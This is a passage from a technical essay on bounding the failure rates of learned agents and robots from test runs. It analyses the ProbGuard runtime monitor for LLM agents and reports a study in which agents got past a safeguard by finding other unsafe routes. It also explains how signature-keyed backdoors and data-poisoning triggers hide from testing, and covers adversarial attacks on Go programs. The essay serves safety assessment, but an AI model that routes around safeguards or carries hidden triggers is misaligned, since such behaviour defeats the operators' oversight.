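The shortcut does not invalidate the proof for states with two or three possible next states. The errors in such a row sum to zero, so their absolute values add up to twice the largest one. For the same reason, the conditioning bound is too large by a factor of two, and the two factors offset each other. This covers the warehouse chain, which has only two possible moves from each state. For larger rows, the whole-row bound of Weissman and colleagues would repair the proof but require more visits.

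### Assuming a smallest probability

An analyst who doesn't know the support can assume a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. Bazille and colleagues name two methods that need this assumption, one by Daca and colleagues (2017) for unbounded properties of Markov chains and one by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) for Markov decision processes and games.

Assuming that every possible move has probability at least $p_{\min}$ lets an analyst rule out moves that never appear. The chance of not seeing a possible move in $n$ departures from its state is at most $(1 - p_{\min})^n$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, 299 departures without the move are enough to rule it out at 95% confidence. An analyst can use the same bound to decide when to stop watching a run that may never end. If a language-model agent repeats the same failing call 299 times, and any way out would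 have a probability of at least 0.01 each time, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that it is stuck.

In data set B, the robot braked late 20 times without a collision. An operator who assumes $p_{\min} = 0.15$ calculates that, if collisions from Late were possible, the probability of seeing none would be at most $0.85^{20}$, or 3.9%. The operator therefore concludes, with more than 95% confidence, that collisions from Late are impossible and the failure probability is exactly zero. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, the same conclusion would require 2,995 late brakings without a collision, or about 150,000 rollouts. The data don't indicate which value of $p_{\min}$ is right.

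Bazille and colleagues consider the assumption mild when every transition is reasonably common, but hard to justify when a system has a very small error rate. They prefer to assume that the support, the set of possible transitions, is known, as it may well be to a system's designer. More recent methods often assume this too, including Meggendorfer and colleagues' method, which reduces the number of samples by merging steps. But a trained policy has no designer who could list its possible transitions, so for the warehouse robot both assumptions are guesses about what the network might do.

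### ProbGuard as a test case

ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025; ASE 2026) applies this theory to monitoring agents. Experts write predicates for a domain and exclude impossible transitions, and the system uses smoothing to learn a chain from recorded runs. At run time, PRISM or a precomputed table gives the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The paper includes a theorem that the learned chain is PAC-correct once every state has been visited as often as Theorem 6 requires. In the experiments, the system learns each chain from 30 runs.

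The first test used Apollo, a self-driving system, in a simulator. The monitor gave advance warning in all seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. ProbGuard also tested the monitor on safe drives in six other scenarios to count false alarms.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
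| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised the alarm in every safe scenario, so an alarm at that setting carries no information. The results at 0.3 are the right basis for judging the monitor. At that setting, it gave more than six seconds of warning in four scenarios and less than a second in the other three. An older monitor, REDriver, usually warned later, but the comparison is incomplete because ProbGuard's developers report no false-alarm rate for REDriver.

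They also call the risk estimates well calibrated. In a left-turn scenario, the chain puts a slow car's collision risk at 47.15% when nobody is ahead and 56.78% when a priority vehicle is ahead. With 30 runs, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is about as large as the difference between the two risks.

In the second test, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini did household tasks in a simulator.

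| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn in the prompt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent makes it safer mainly by preventing it from doing anything. A monitor that stopped every run at the first step would eliminate unsafe runs. The warning in the prompt is more impressive because it removed about two thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite this figure in their review, and they give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main empirical claims, each based on one or two studies. They also describe a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most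 settings the agents still finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes.

### How far 30 runs are from a guarantee

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated how many runs a guarantee would need at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. For one property, they give 185 to 1,016 runs. Theorem 3 never requires more than 185 at these values, and they don't explain why some scenarios would need more. For a guarantee covering all of CTL, the household chains, whose conditioning is between 1 and 481, would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

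In the driving chains, the conditioning is between $10^7$ and $10^8$. Even at the lower end, the factor $(\frac{11}{10}B)^2$ is about $10^{14}$, and the rest of the formula multiplies this by a little under 100, so each state would need about $10^{16}$ visits. The monitor records one state every tenth of a second, so recording that many visits would take around 30 million years of driving.

This number is so large partly because of the recording method. The car stays in the same abstract state between readings more than 99.9% of the time, much like the three-state system that waits in state 1. For that system, Theorem 6 requires about 14 million visits to state 1. An analyst who recorded only changes of state would see two possible moves from state 1, each with probability 0.5, and would need only 185 moves, which take about 92,500 steps to collect. Collision probabilities don't depend on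 how long the car waits in a state, so recording only changes of state could also greatly reduce the data needed to certify the driving chains.

It wouldn't work for the traffic laws, which have deadlines. One requires the car to stop within ten seconds of a yellow light. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, so that missing the deadline means reaching a violation state. The conditioning then has to be computed from the larger chain that includes the countdown.

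For driving, ProbGuard drops smoothing and relies on Theorem 3. It acknowledges that this gives up a guarantee that covers all of CTL, but still applies the theorem to "the reachability property ProbGuard checks at runtime". Theorem 3 concerns the probability of failure from the start state, whereas the monitor checks the probability from the current state. Bazille and colleagues point out that the step linking the chain's failure probability to the observed share of failures doesn't generally hold for intermediate states.

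Data set A has 1,000 rollouts, far more than the 185 that Theorem 3 requires, so the estimated failure probability from Clear is within 0.1 of the truth at 95% confidence. But only 20 of those rollouts pass through Late, and one of them ends in a collision, which gives an estimate of 0.05 with a 95% upper limit of 0.216. The error could easily be more than 0.1 in Late, the state where a monitor's answer matters most. To get the same guarantee for Late by counting, the operator would need up to 185 rollouts that pass through it, which would take about 9,250 rollouts in total.

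Theorem 6 would cover ProbGuard's monitor, because its proof bounds the largest error over all starting states, but it requires $10^{16}$ visits. The guarantee that needs a practical number of visits does not cover this use.

The developers reply that they never set out to certify these chains. They deliberately used few runs, to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with a realistic amount of data. This is reasonable, and the household results support it. The drop from 40.63% to 14.07% was measured on the monitored agent, so it would hold even if every probability in the chain were wrong. But the evidence for safety is then the count of unsafe runs with the monitor on, which does not depend on the PAC theorem, and an operator who wants a certificate should compute it from that count.

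### What an error of 0.1 allows, and what no $\varepsilon$ covers

All of these figures use an absolute error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. After 46 rollouts without a collision, the warehouse chain gives a failure probability of zero, which satisfies the guarantee whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in eleven. An error of 0.1 is tolerable for a household agent that is unsafe in 40% of its runs, but it is 100 times the failure probability of 0.001 that the robot's operator wants to estimate. If $\varepsilon$ is reduced to half that probability, 0.0005, Theorem 3 requires about 39,000 rollouts.

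No choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can fix a wrong abstraction. The theorems compare the learned chain with a true chain on the same states, and if the abstraction merges situations that behave differently, no such true chain exists. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction.

Suppose a car always takes exactly five seconds to stop after the light turns yellow, and a single state covers all 50 readings taken in that time. The learned chain stays in that state with probability 0.98 at each step, so it gives a probability of $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, of missing the ten-second deadline. The true probability is zero, and even a million rollouts would not change the estimate. Here the error only causes false alarms, but merging loaded and unloaded robots into one state hides a risk in the same way.

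An abstraction can also be adequate for the policy that produced the data but fail when the policy changes. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) construct an example with two situations that differ only in the consequences of one action, which earns a small reward in the first and a very large penalty in the second. The original policy almost never takes this action, so the two situations look alike in its data and merging them seems justified. A new policy that always takes the action then does worse than the old one. ProbGuard's warnings are meant to change what the agent does next, but its chain was learned from runs without them. The chain's probabilities therefore describe an agent that ignores the warning, so they can justify raising the alarm but don't show how safe the agent is afterwards.

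## States and transitions that never appeared in the rollouts

The 1,000 rollouts in data set B never took the transition from Late to Collision or contained any other collision, so the fitted chain contains no collisions. Rollouts can also miss things that nobody thought to look for. The warehouse may have a loading ramp that the robot never used while the operator was recording, which makes the ramp an unvisited state. The floor may have been dry during all 200 visits to Near, in which case the first encounter with a person on a wet floor will still count as Near.

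| Missing from the rollouts | Plain counting | Smoothing | Known support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp, a state never visited | No path leads there | Equal probabilities for all allowed moves from it | Shows that the robot can get there, not how often |
| Late to Collision, a move never taken | Probability zero | Positive probability that depends on the constant | Shows that the move is possible, not how likely it is |
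| A wet floor, hidden inside Near | Same probabilities as the rest of Near | No change | No change |

The table doesn't help with the wet floor because its states don't include floor conditions. The operator would have to add them before the log could show that no rollout included a wet floor.

### How the smoothing constant sets the answer

Smoothing adds a constant $\alpha$ to the count of every allowed move. Late has two allowed moves and 20 departures, so a collision from Late gets probability $\alpha/(20+2\alpha)$. If the other rows keep their plain counts, the failure probability of a run is

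$$\frac{\alpha}{1000 + 101\,\alpha}.$$

With the same data, the estimate is about 0.0001 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.0009 for $\alpha = 1$, and 0.005 for $\alpha = 10$, and it approaches 0.0099 for very large constants. For small constants, the formula amounts to adding $\alpha$ imaginary collisions to 1,000 real runs, so the operator's choice of $\alpha$ determines the estimate.

The failure probability also depends on which moves the operator allows. If the operator allows moves from Clear, Near and Late to all five states and adds 1 to each count, the log gains three imaginary collisions instead of one, and the failure probability rises to 0.0029. A state without any visits is a worse problem, because smoothing alone sets the probabilities of its moves. Suppose the robot can reach the ramp from Clear, and can go from the ramp to Clear or Collision. Smoothing gives each move from the ramp a probability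 of one half, whatever the constant. With $\alpha = 1$ in Clear's row, the ramp alone adds about 0.0005 to the failure probability, although the robot was never observed there.

In ProbGuard, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues set the smoothing constant to 1, which strongly affects the estimates when the log has only 30 runs. In a state with three visits and three allowed moves, a move that never happened gets a probability of 1/6. Their driving chains use unsmoothed counts, so any route to a collision that none of the 30 runs took has probability zero.

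Confidence intervals require a list of possible moves, though not a constant. The interval chain's earlier limit of 0.0067 for data set B was based on the assumption that a robot can collide only from Late. If the operator can't rule out direct collisions from Clear and Near, the calculation needs five upper limits instead of three. With an error probability of 1% for each limit, the overall confidence is 95%.

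| Move | Count in B | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to Near | 200 of 1,200 | 0.193 |
| Clear to Collision | 0 of 1,200 | 0.0038 |
| Near to Late | 20 of 200 | 0.160 |
| Near to Collision | 0 of 200 | 0.023 |
| Late to Collision | 0 of 20 | 0.206 |

The worst-case failure probability is now about 0.018, and direct collisions from Clear and Near account for more than half of it. Every further move the operator can't rule out would raise it again. Counting the runs that ended in a collision still gives 0.0030, because the count doesn't depend on how a robot reached the collision.

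### Estimating how often a new rollout will leave the observed states

The rollouts can't show what happens on the ramp, but they can be used to estimate how often new rollouts will reach states that haven't been seen before. Suppose the operator uses a finer abstraction, with several hundred states, that also records the aisle, load and speed, and that in 12 of the 1,000 rollouts the robot visited a state it visited in no other. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next rollout contains a new state is then 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

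I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain it as a leave-one-out estimate. The method removes each of the 1,000 rollouts from the log in turn and checks whether it contains a state that the other 999 lack. Twelve rollouts do, or 1.2%. On average, this share equals the probability that, after 999 rollouts, the next one contains a new state, and one more rollout hardly changes that probability.

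Statisticians call the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen the missing mass. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz for $N$ independent observations: the missing mass exceeds its average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-N\varepsilon^2}$, and the same holds for falling short of it. The estimate fluctuates too, since replacing one observation can change the number of kinds seen exactly once by two. Together these give a margin of

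$$\frac1N + (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

at confidence $1-\gamma$. For 1,000 observations at 95%, this is 16 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 17%. Strictly, the bound doesn't even apply to the warehouse, because it assumes that each observation is a single item. A rollout visits many states, and removing one rollout can leave several others as the only visitors to some state.

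A cruder method works better. The operator lists every state in the first 500 rollouts and checks the other 500 against the list. If ten of those contain an unlisted state, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability that a new rollout will contain one is 3.4%. This limit requires only that the rollouts are independent and that conditions stay the same. It also holds for the list from all 1,000 rollouts, since adding states to the list can't make a rollout more likely to contain an unlisted one.

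Good–Turing doesn't help with data set B. If the 20 late brakings happened in different rollouts, every move in B occurs in at least 20 rollouts, so no move is unique to one rollout and the estimate for new moves is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent for every distribution if error is measured relative to the missing mass. An operator who needs to tell a missing mass of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand must therefore make assumptions about the probabilities of rare states.

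A state visited once is hardly better understood than one never visited. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore sets a minimum number of observations per state and estimates how much of deployment falls in states below that minimum. The estimate also indicates how often a system should decline to act. If the warehouse operator set the minimum at 50 visits, even Late, which about 2% of runs reach, would be a blind spot.

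### Missing mass in a single recording

The estimate of 1.2% counts rollouts rather than individual steps. This matters because a robot that gets stuck in an odd corner for 30 steps visits the same state 30 times in a row. Counting steps would make this state seem common, although only one rollout reached it.

If a system can't be restarted, the missing mass has to be estimated from the steps of a single trajectory. Pananjady and colleagues show that the Good–Turing estimate, the fraction of steps spent in states that occur exactly once, can then be badly wrong. In their example, a chain stays in its current state with high probability and otherwise jumps to a state drawn uniformly from a huge number of states. Suppose there are a million states and the chain draws a new one at 1% of its steps. A recording of 1,000 steps then contains about 11 different states, so the missing mass is over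 99.99%. But the Good–Turing estimate is below 1% on average, because the chain stays in each state for about 100 steps and hardly any state occurs exactly once. A longer recording doesn't remove the error if the number of states is large enough.

Their remedy is to leave out a window around each step as well as the step itself. The estimator then judges whether a step would have been a surprise by comparing it only with steps far enough away to be nearly independent of it. The mean squared error is roughly proportional to the mixing time divided by the length of the recording, regardless of the number of states. No method can improve on this in general by more than a logarithmic factor. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, and Pananjady and colleagues also tested a way to choose its length from the data.

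The result is the long-run share of time the system will spend in unvisited states. In a water-treatment plant, a tank may still overflow in a state that takes up only a millionth of the time.

### Abstractions built from sampled trajectories

The scenario approach, a theory of decisions based on random samples, bounds the probability that a new sample will contradict the decision. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) uses it to bound how often a system will do something that its finite-state model can't.

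Each state of the model is a short sequence of consecutive outputs. A state can lead to any state in the model that drops its first output and adds one at the end, so "Clear, Near, Late" can lead to "Near, Late, Clear". The model has no transition probabilities and contains every sequence that occurred in the $N$ sampled trajectories. The guarantee depends on the complexity $s$, the smallest number of trajectories that together contain all the observed sequences. If a few trajectories are enough, the rest added no new sequences, which suggests that little is missing from the model.

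Take the single moves in data set B as the sequences. Two rollouts contain all five: one with a late braking, and one in which the robot went from Near straight back to Clear. The other 998 showed nothing new. Had the operator picked these two rollouts in advance, the 95% limit on the probability of a new move would be 0.3%. But the operator found them by looking through the log, so the bound has to allow for all 499,500 pairs and for the possibility that some other number of rollouts had been necessary. A simple version, with error probability $\beta$, is

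$$\varepsilon = 1 - \left(\frac{\beta}{N\binom{N}{s}}\right)^{1/(N-s)}.$$

For $N = 1000$, $s = 2$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this gives a bound of 2.3%. Splitting the log in half, as before, gives 0.6%, so the simple formula is looser here, though scenario theory also has tighter ones. Both bounds cover a collision from any state, and neither requires a list of possible moves.

The guarantee holds only for runs as long as the sampled ones. Coppola and colleagues illustrate this with a number between 0 and 1 that halves at every step until it falls to a threshold, then jumps back above one half. With a threshold of 0.001 and a random start, a recording of two readings has a 0.001 probability of including the jump. There is a 37% chance that none of a thousand such recordings includes it, even though every trajectory jumps within 12 readings.

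Coppola and colleagues extend the guarantee to unlimited horizons for deterministic systems, in which only the initial state is random. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2024) does the same for systems that also receive control inputs. These extensions don't cover a warehouse with unpredictable people, which isn't deterministic, but the argument for runs of a fixed length needs only independent samples.

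### Treating every departure as a failure

A run that fails either leaves the observed behaviour or fails within it, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{departure}) + P(\text{failure without departure}).$$

Nobody knows what happens after a rollout leaves the list of states, so the cautious assumption is that every departure ends in failure. In the finer abstraction, ten of the 500 rollouts held back for checking left the list, and none of the 500 collided. Counting departures and collisions as failures gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3.4% on the total failure probability.

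This is more than ten times the limit from counting collisions, which already includes collisions in unfamiliar states. An operator whose log records every failure therefore has no reason to use the limit on departures, but it becomes useful when the log doesn't record failures. Suppose the robot sometimes damages fragile goods, and customers discover this weeks later. If engineers can establish from the robot's design that it doesn't damage anything in the listed states, then all damage happens after departures, and the 3.4% limit applies to it. The same reasoning applies to Coppola and colleagues' models, because every failure is a departure if the model contains no path to a failure.

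The operator can also program the robot to stop whenever it enters a state that isn't on the list. At 200 runs a day, the Good–Turing estimate predicts two or three stops a day, and the limit works out to about seven. This makes the robot safer only if stopping is safe, which it usually is in a warehouse aisle but not on a motorway. The robot won't stop for the wet floor, because a person nearby on a wet floor still counts as Near.

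### When somebody else chooses the inputs

All these limits are averages over the conditions under which the operator recorded the rollouts, but an adversary chooses the conditions. The chain fitted to data set A shows part of the effect. Its failure probability is 0.001 from Clear but 0.051 from Late, so someone who can make runs start in Late raises the risk about fiftyfold. Someone who steps up to the robot every time it returns to Clear raises the risk further. The robot then never finishes, and each encounter ends in a collision with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so a collision is eventually certain and takes 200 encounters on average.

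That calculation still assumes that the robot reacts to the adversary as it did to ordinary staff. Research on the board game Go shows how wrong that assumption can be. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human. Their program is a weak Go player that wins by luring KataGo into a position where it fails to detect that a ring-shaped group of its own stones is about to be captured. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer.

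An evaluator who had watched KataGo win 1,000 games against randomly chosen human players could have certified, with 95% confidence, that it loses at most 0.3% of such games. That certificate would remain true after the attack, because the attacker is not a randomly chosen human player.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against them. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-picked examples of the attack to its training. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cyclic attacks also beat. The table gives the attackers' win rates against the original program and the first two defences. Search is the number of positions KataGo examines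 per move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | Attack | Search | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
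| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

The "gift" attack exploits a different blunder. KataGo gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. Search helps against some attacks. According to the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*, the 81% win rate in the last row drops to 4% when KataGo examines 4,096 positions per move.

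After nine rounds, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, but it still lost to new variants that look almost the same to a human. *Position* (2025) describes the same cycle in research on other neural networks, where each defence is built for a specific attack and an attacker needs only one undefended route. An operator who adds every known failure to the test set can likewise expect the failure rate on that set to go down, but the policy may fail just as often against the next attacker.

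A later defence, *ResTNet* (2024), mixes convolutional and transformer layers so that the network takes in more of the whole board. It significantly lowered the success rate of an existing ring attack from 70.44%, but KataGo's earlier defences also held up well until somebody trained a new attack. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a live stream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", with chaotic moves that the program follows until it is worn down. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he claimed that this works even when the program gets a head start of nine stones, but he gave no win rate. Wang and colleagues had already shown that human experts can beat such programs consistently.

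### Backdoors that testing can't find

Nobody planted the weakness in KataGo. An adversary who trains a policy is a worse problem, because they can plant a weakness and hide it from testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test of its behaviour can reveal it.

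The construction uses digital signatures. The altered network checks whether part of its input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the network gives the output the attacker wants; otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Anyone with the secret key can turn an ordinary input into a trigger by changing it slightly. Without the key, finding a trigger means forging a signature, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. If each rollout had a one in $2^{128}$ chance of hitting a trigger by accident, even a billion rollouts would almost certainly not reveal the backdoor.

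Here too the certificate is correct. As long as nobody uses the key, the altered policy fails exactly as often as the original, so a bound from rollouts holds for both. But the operator cannot tell from the rollouts which of the two policies they have bought.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which requires neither cryptography nor a dishonest developer. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a sticker on a box, with the behaviour they want. The trained model can then behave normally until the trigger appears, and ordinary rollouts are unlikely to contain the trigger.

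### Evidence other than rollouts

Another way to look for missing states and transitions is to use an attacker. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, even one that ordinary rollouts might never have revealed. A failed attack is harder to interpret because the result depends on how hard the attacker tried. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose measuring robustness by the computing power an attack requires. The "gift" attack took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim, and the attacker in the table's last row took less than 5%. A report that an attacker found nothing with a stated amount of computing power is useful evidence, but it isn't a probability and can't be added to one. It is also weak evidence against cryptographic backdoors, since an attacker without the key won't find those with any realistic amount of computing power.

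Inspecting the network's weights could reveal some backdoors that testing misses. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a backdoor can stay hidden from someone who sees all the weights and the training data, at least for one particular training method. The alternative is to control who trains the policy, what data they use, and who can alter it afterwards. This reduces the opportunity to plant a backdoor, but it wouldn't have prevented the weakness in KataGo, which arose in ordinary training.

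For the warehouse, the best evidence may come from testing a safety device that is independent of the policy. Suppose a separate scanner, which the policy can't override, cuts power to the motors whenever a person comes within braking distance, and that distance allows for a wet floor. If tests show that the scanner fails at most once in 1,000 times, then even an adversary who makes the robot brake late at every encounter causes a collision in at most one encounter in 1,000, provided the adversary can't also interfere with the scanner. This bound depends on the scanner, the brakes and the floor, so the operator doesn't have to guess what the network might do in a state that no rollout visited.

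## Certifying failures too rare to have been seen

Showing that the warehouse scanner fails at most once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 tests without a single failure. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson limit after $n$ independent runs without a failure is about $3/n$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. An operator can also solve the formula for the number of runs needed to show that a failure probability is below a target.

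| Target | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure | Time without failure, at 200 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 15 days |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 41 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 41,000 years |

A robot that only just meets its target passes the failure-free test 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing three million runs without a collision, it needs a true failure probability of about one in 28 million, which is 28 times lower than the target.

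### Why testing alone runs out

Aviation engineers faced the same problem with life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody can show by testing that such software fails less than once in a billion hours. A test with three billion failure-free hours would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running in parallel. If the engineers fix anything during the test, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

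Butler and Finelli also examined the common shortcut of installing several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. Two safety devices that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses if their failures were independent. But if the second device fails in 1% of the cases where the first does, they fail together once in 100,000 uses. Showing that the second fails in at most 0.1% of those cases requires about 3,000 failures of the first, which would take three million uses, as many as testing the pair directly.

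Engineers could collect the 3,000 cases quickly by switching off the first device. But the test might then leave out whatever makes both devices fail at once, such as dust on both lenses.

### 271 million driverless miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to work out what developers of self-driving cars can demonstrate before release. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor pointed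 out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover that distance in 14 years. But a fleet that large would already be in ordinary use, so it could not provide evidence before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's best case. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national rate. With one death, the limit would be 1.75. Waymo considers the distance too short to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes.

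Injuries are common enough for a firm answer. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.8. The human figures are a larger source of uncertainty because, for example, the injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported.

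An independent study, summarized by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the kind of crashes that people typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

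So the record supports the claim that, in the past, Waymo's fleet injured people less often than human drivers would have on surface streets in five urban areas, averaged over all the software versions it used. It doesn't support the same claim about freeways, which Waymo excludes from the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California barred the driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, partly because three of them had entered the same construction closure on one day. Nobody was hurt. The usual confidence intervals assume that events are independent, and these were not, because the three cars made the same mistake in the same place.

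Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, cautions that the software and the vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. A new version has to build up its own record, and it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its rate of such crashes is below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover this distance in weeks, but even the entire record is too short to show the same for deaths.

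### Starting from a prior

Littlewood and Strigini, also writing in 1993, described the limits of testing in Bayesian terms. Someone with no other evidence, they argued, should give a system that has run for a long time without failure only about even odds of getting through the same length of time again. With a uniform prior on the failure probability, the chance that another $n$ runs all succeed after $n$ successes is

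$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1},$$

which is 50% for the 1,000 rollouts in data set B.

Developers usually have evidence besides mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before the first mile, so the paper asks how much driving adds to that confidence.

The answer depends on how much confidence there was. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure, before any testing, that a robot's failure probability is at most $10^{-7}$, and that they want to be 95% sure it is at most $10^{-6}$. They have no opinion on how their belief is spread within these ranges, so they assume the least favourable case. This puts the 90% at exactly $10^{-7}$ and the other 10% just above $10^{-6}$, where a bad robot is hardest to tell from a good one. After $n$ runs without a failure,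 Bayes' rule gives a confidence of

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-7})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-7})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-6})^n}.$$

This reaches 95% after about 830,000 runs, compared with three million for the zero-failure bound. But if the engineers are only 50% sure at the start, they need 3.3 million runs, which is more than the bound requires, and if they are already 95% sure, they need no tests.

The saving therefore comes from the evidence behind the 90%. For an aircraft's computer, that evidence might be a reviewed specification and a code review. A trained policy has no readable code, and earlier rollouts can't justify the prior if the operator also counts them among the $n$ runs.

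### Restarting from Late

A chain can help when the operator can start runs in an intermediate state, because it can combine those runs with complete rollouts, which a plain count of failures can't do. With complete rollouts alone, the chain only returns the observed failure rate.

Suppose that the 20 late brakings in data set B happened in different rollouts. Engineers now put the robot into Late 2,000 times and let each run continue to its end, and none of these runs ends in a collision. If every collision passes through Late, the failure probability is the probability of ever reaching Late multiplied by the probability of colliding after first getting there. With an error allowance of 2.5% for each factor, the Clopper–Pearson limits are 0.0307 for 20 rollouts in 1,000 and 0.00184 for no collision in 2,000. So with 95% confidence,

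$$P(\text{failure}) \le 0.0307 \times 0.00184 \approx 0.00006.$$

Counting alone gave 0.003. To get the same limit from ordinary rollouts, the operator would need about 53,000 of them without a collision.

The new limit depends on three premises that the old one didn't need:

- Collisions occur only through Late. The restarts contain no information about a robot that hits somebody without braking late first. If the operator can't rule this out, only the original 1,000 rollouts bear on it, and the limit goes back to about 0.003.
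- The restarts resemble natural arrivals. Suppose the engineers used unloaded robots for safety's sake, while in real operation half of the late robots are loaded and 10% of those collide. All 2,000 restarts would end well, but the true failure probability would be 0.001, over 17 times the limit.
- Late carries all the relevant history, so that one arrival is as good as another.

The engineers could try to satisfy the second premise by saving the full situation at each of the 20 natural arrivals and restarting 100 times from each. This makes the restarts realistic, but the result then depends more on the third premise. If some hidden feature of an arrival decides whether it ends in a collision, all 100 restarts from that arrival end the same way, and the engineers have only 20 independent observations. The limit for a collision from Late is then 0.168, and the product is 0.0052, which is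 a worse limit than counting gives.

### Importance splitting

Restarts also help when learning stalls because a state is rarely reached. Bazille and colleagues' repair system has three types of component, with three of each, and its 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states record how many of each type are broken. Their method was delayed by waiting for the state in which all nine components are broken. An analyst who could start the system in that state would avoid the wait, but would not learn how often the system reaches it.

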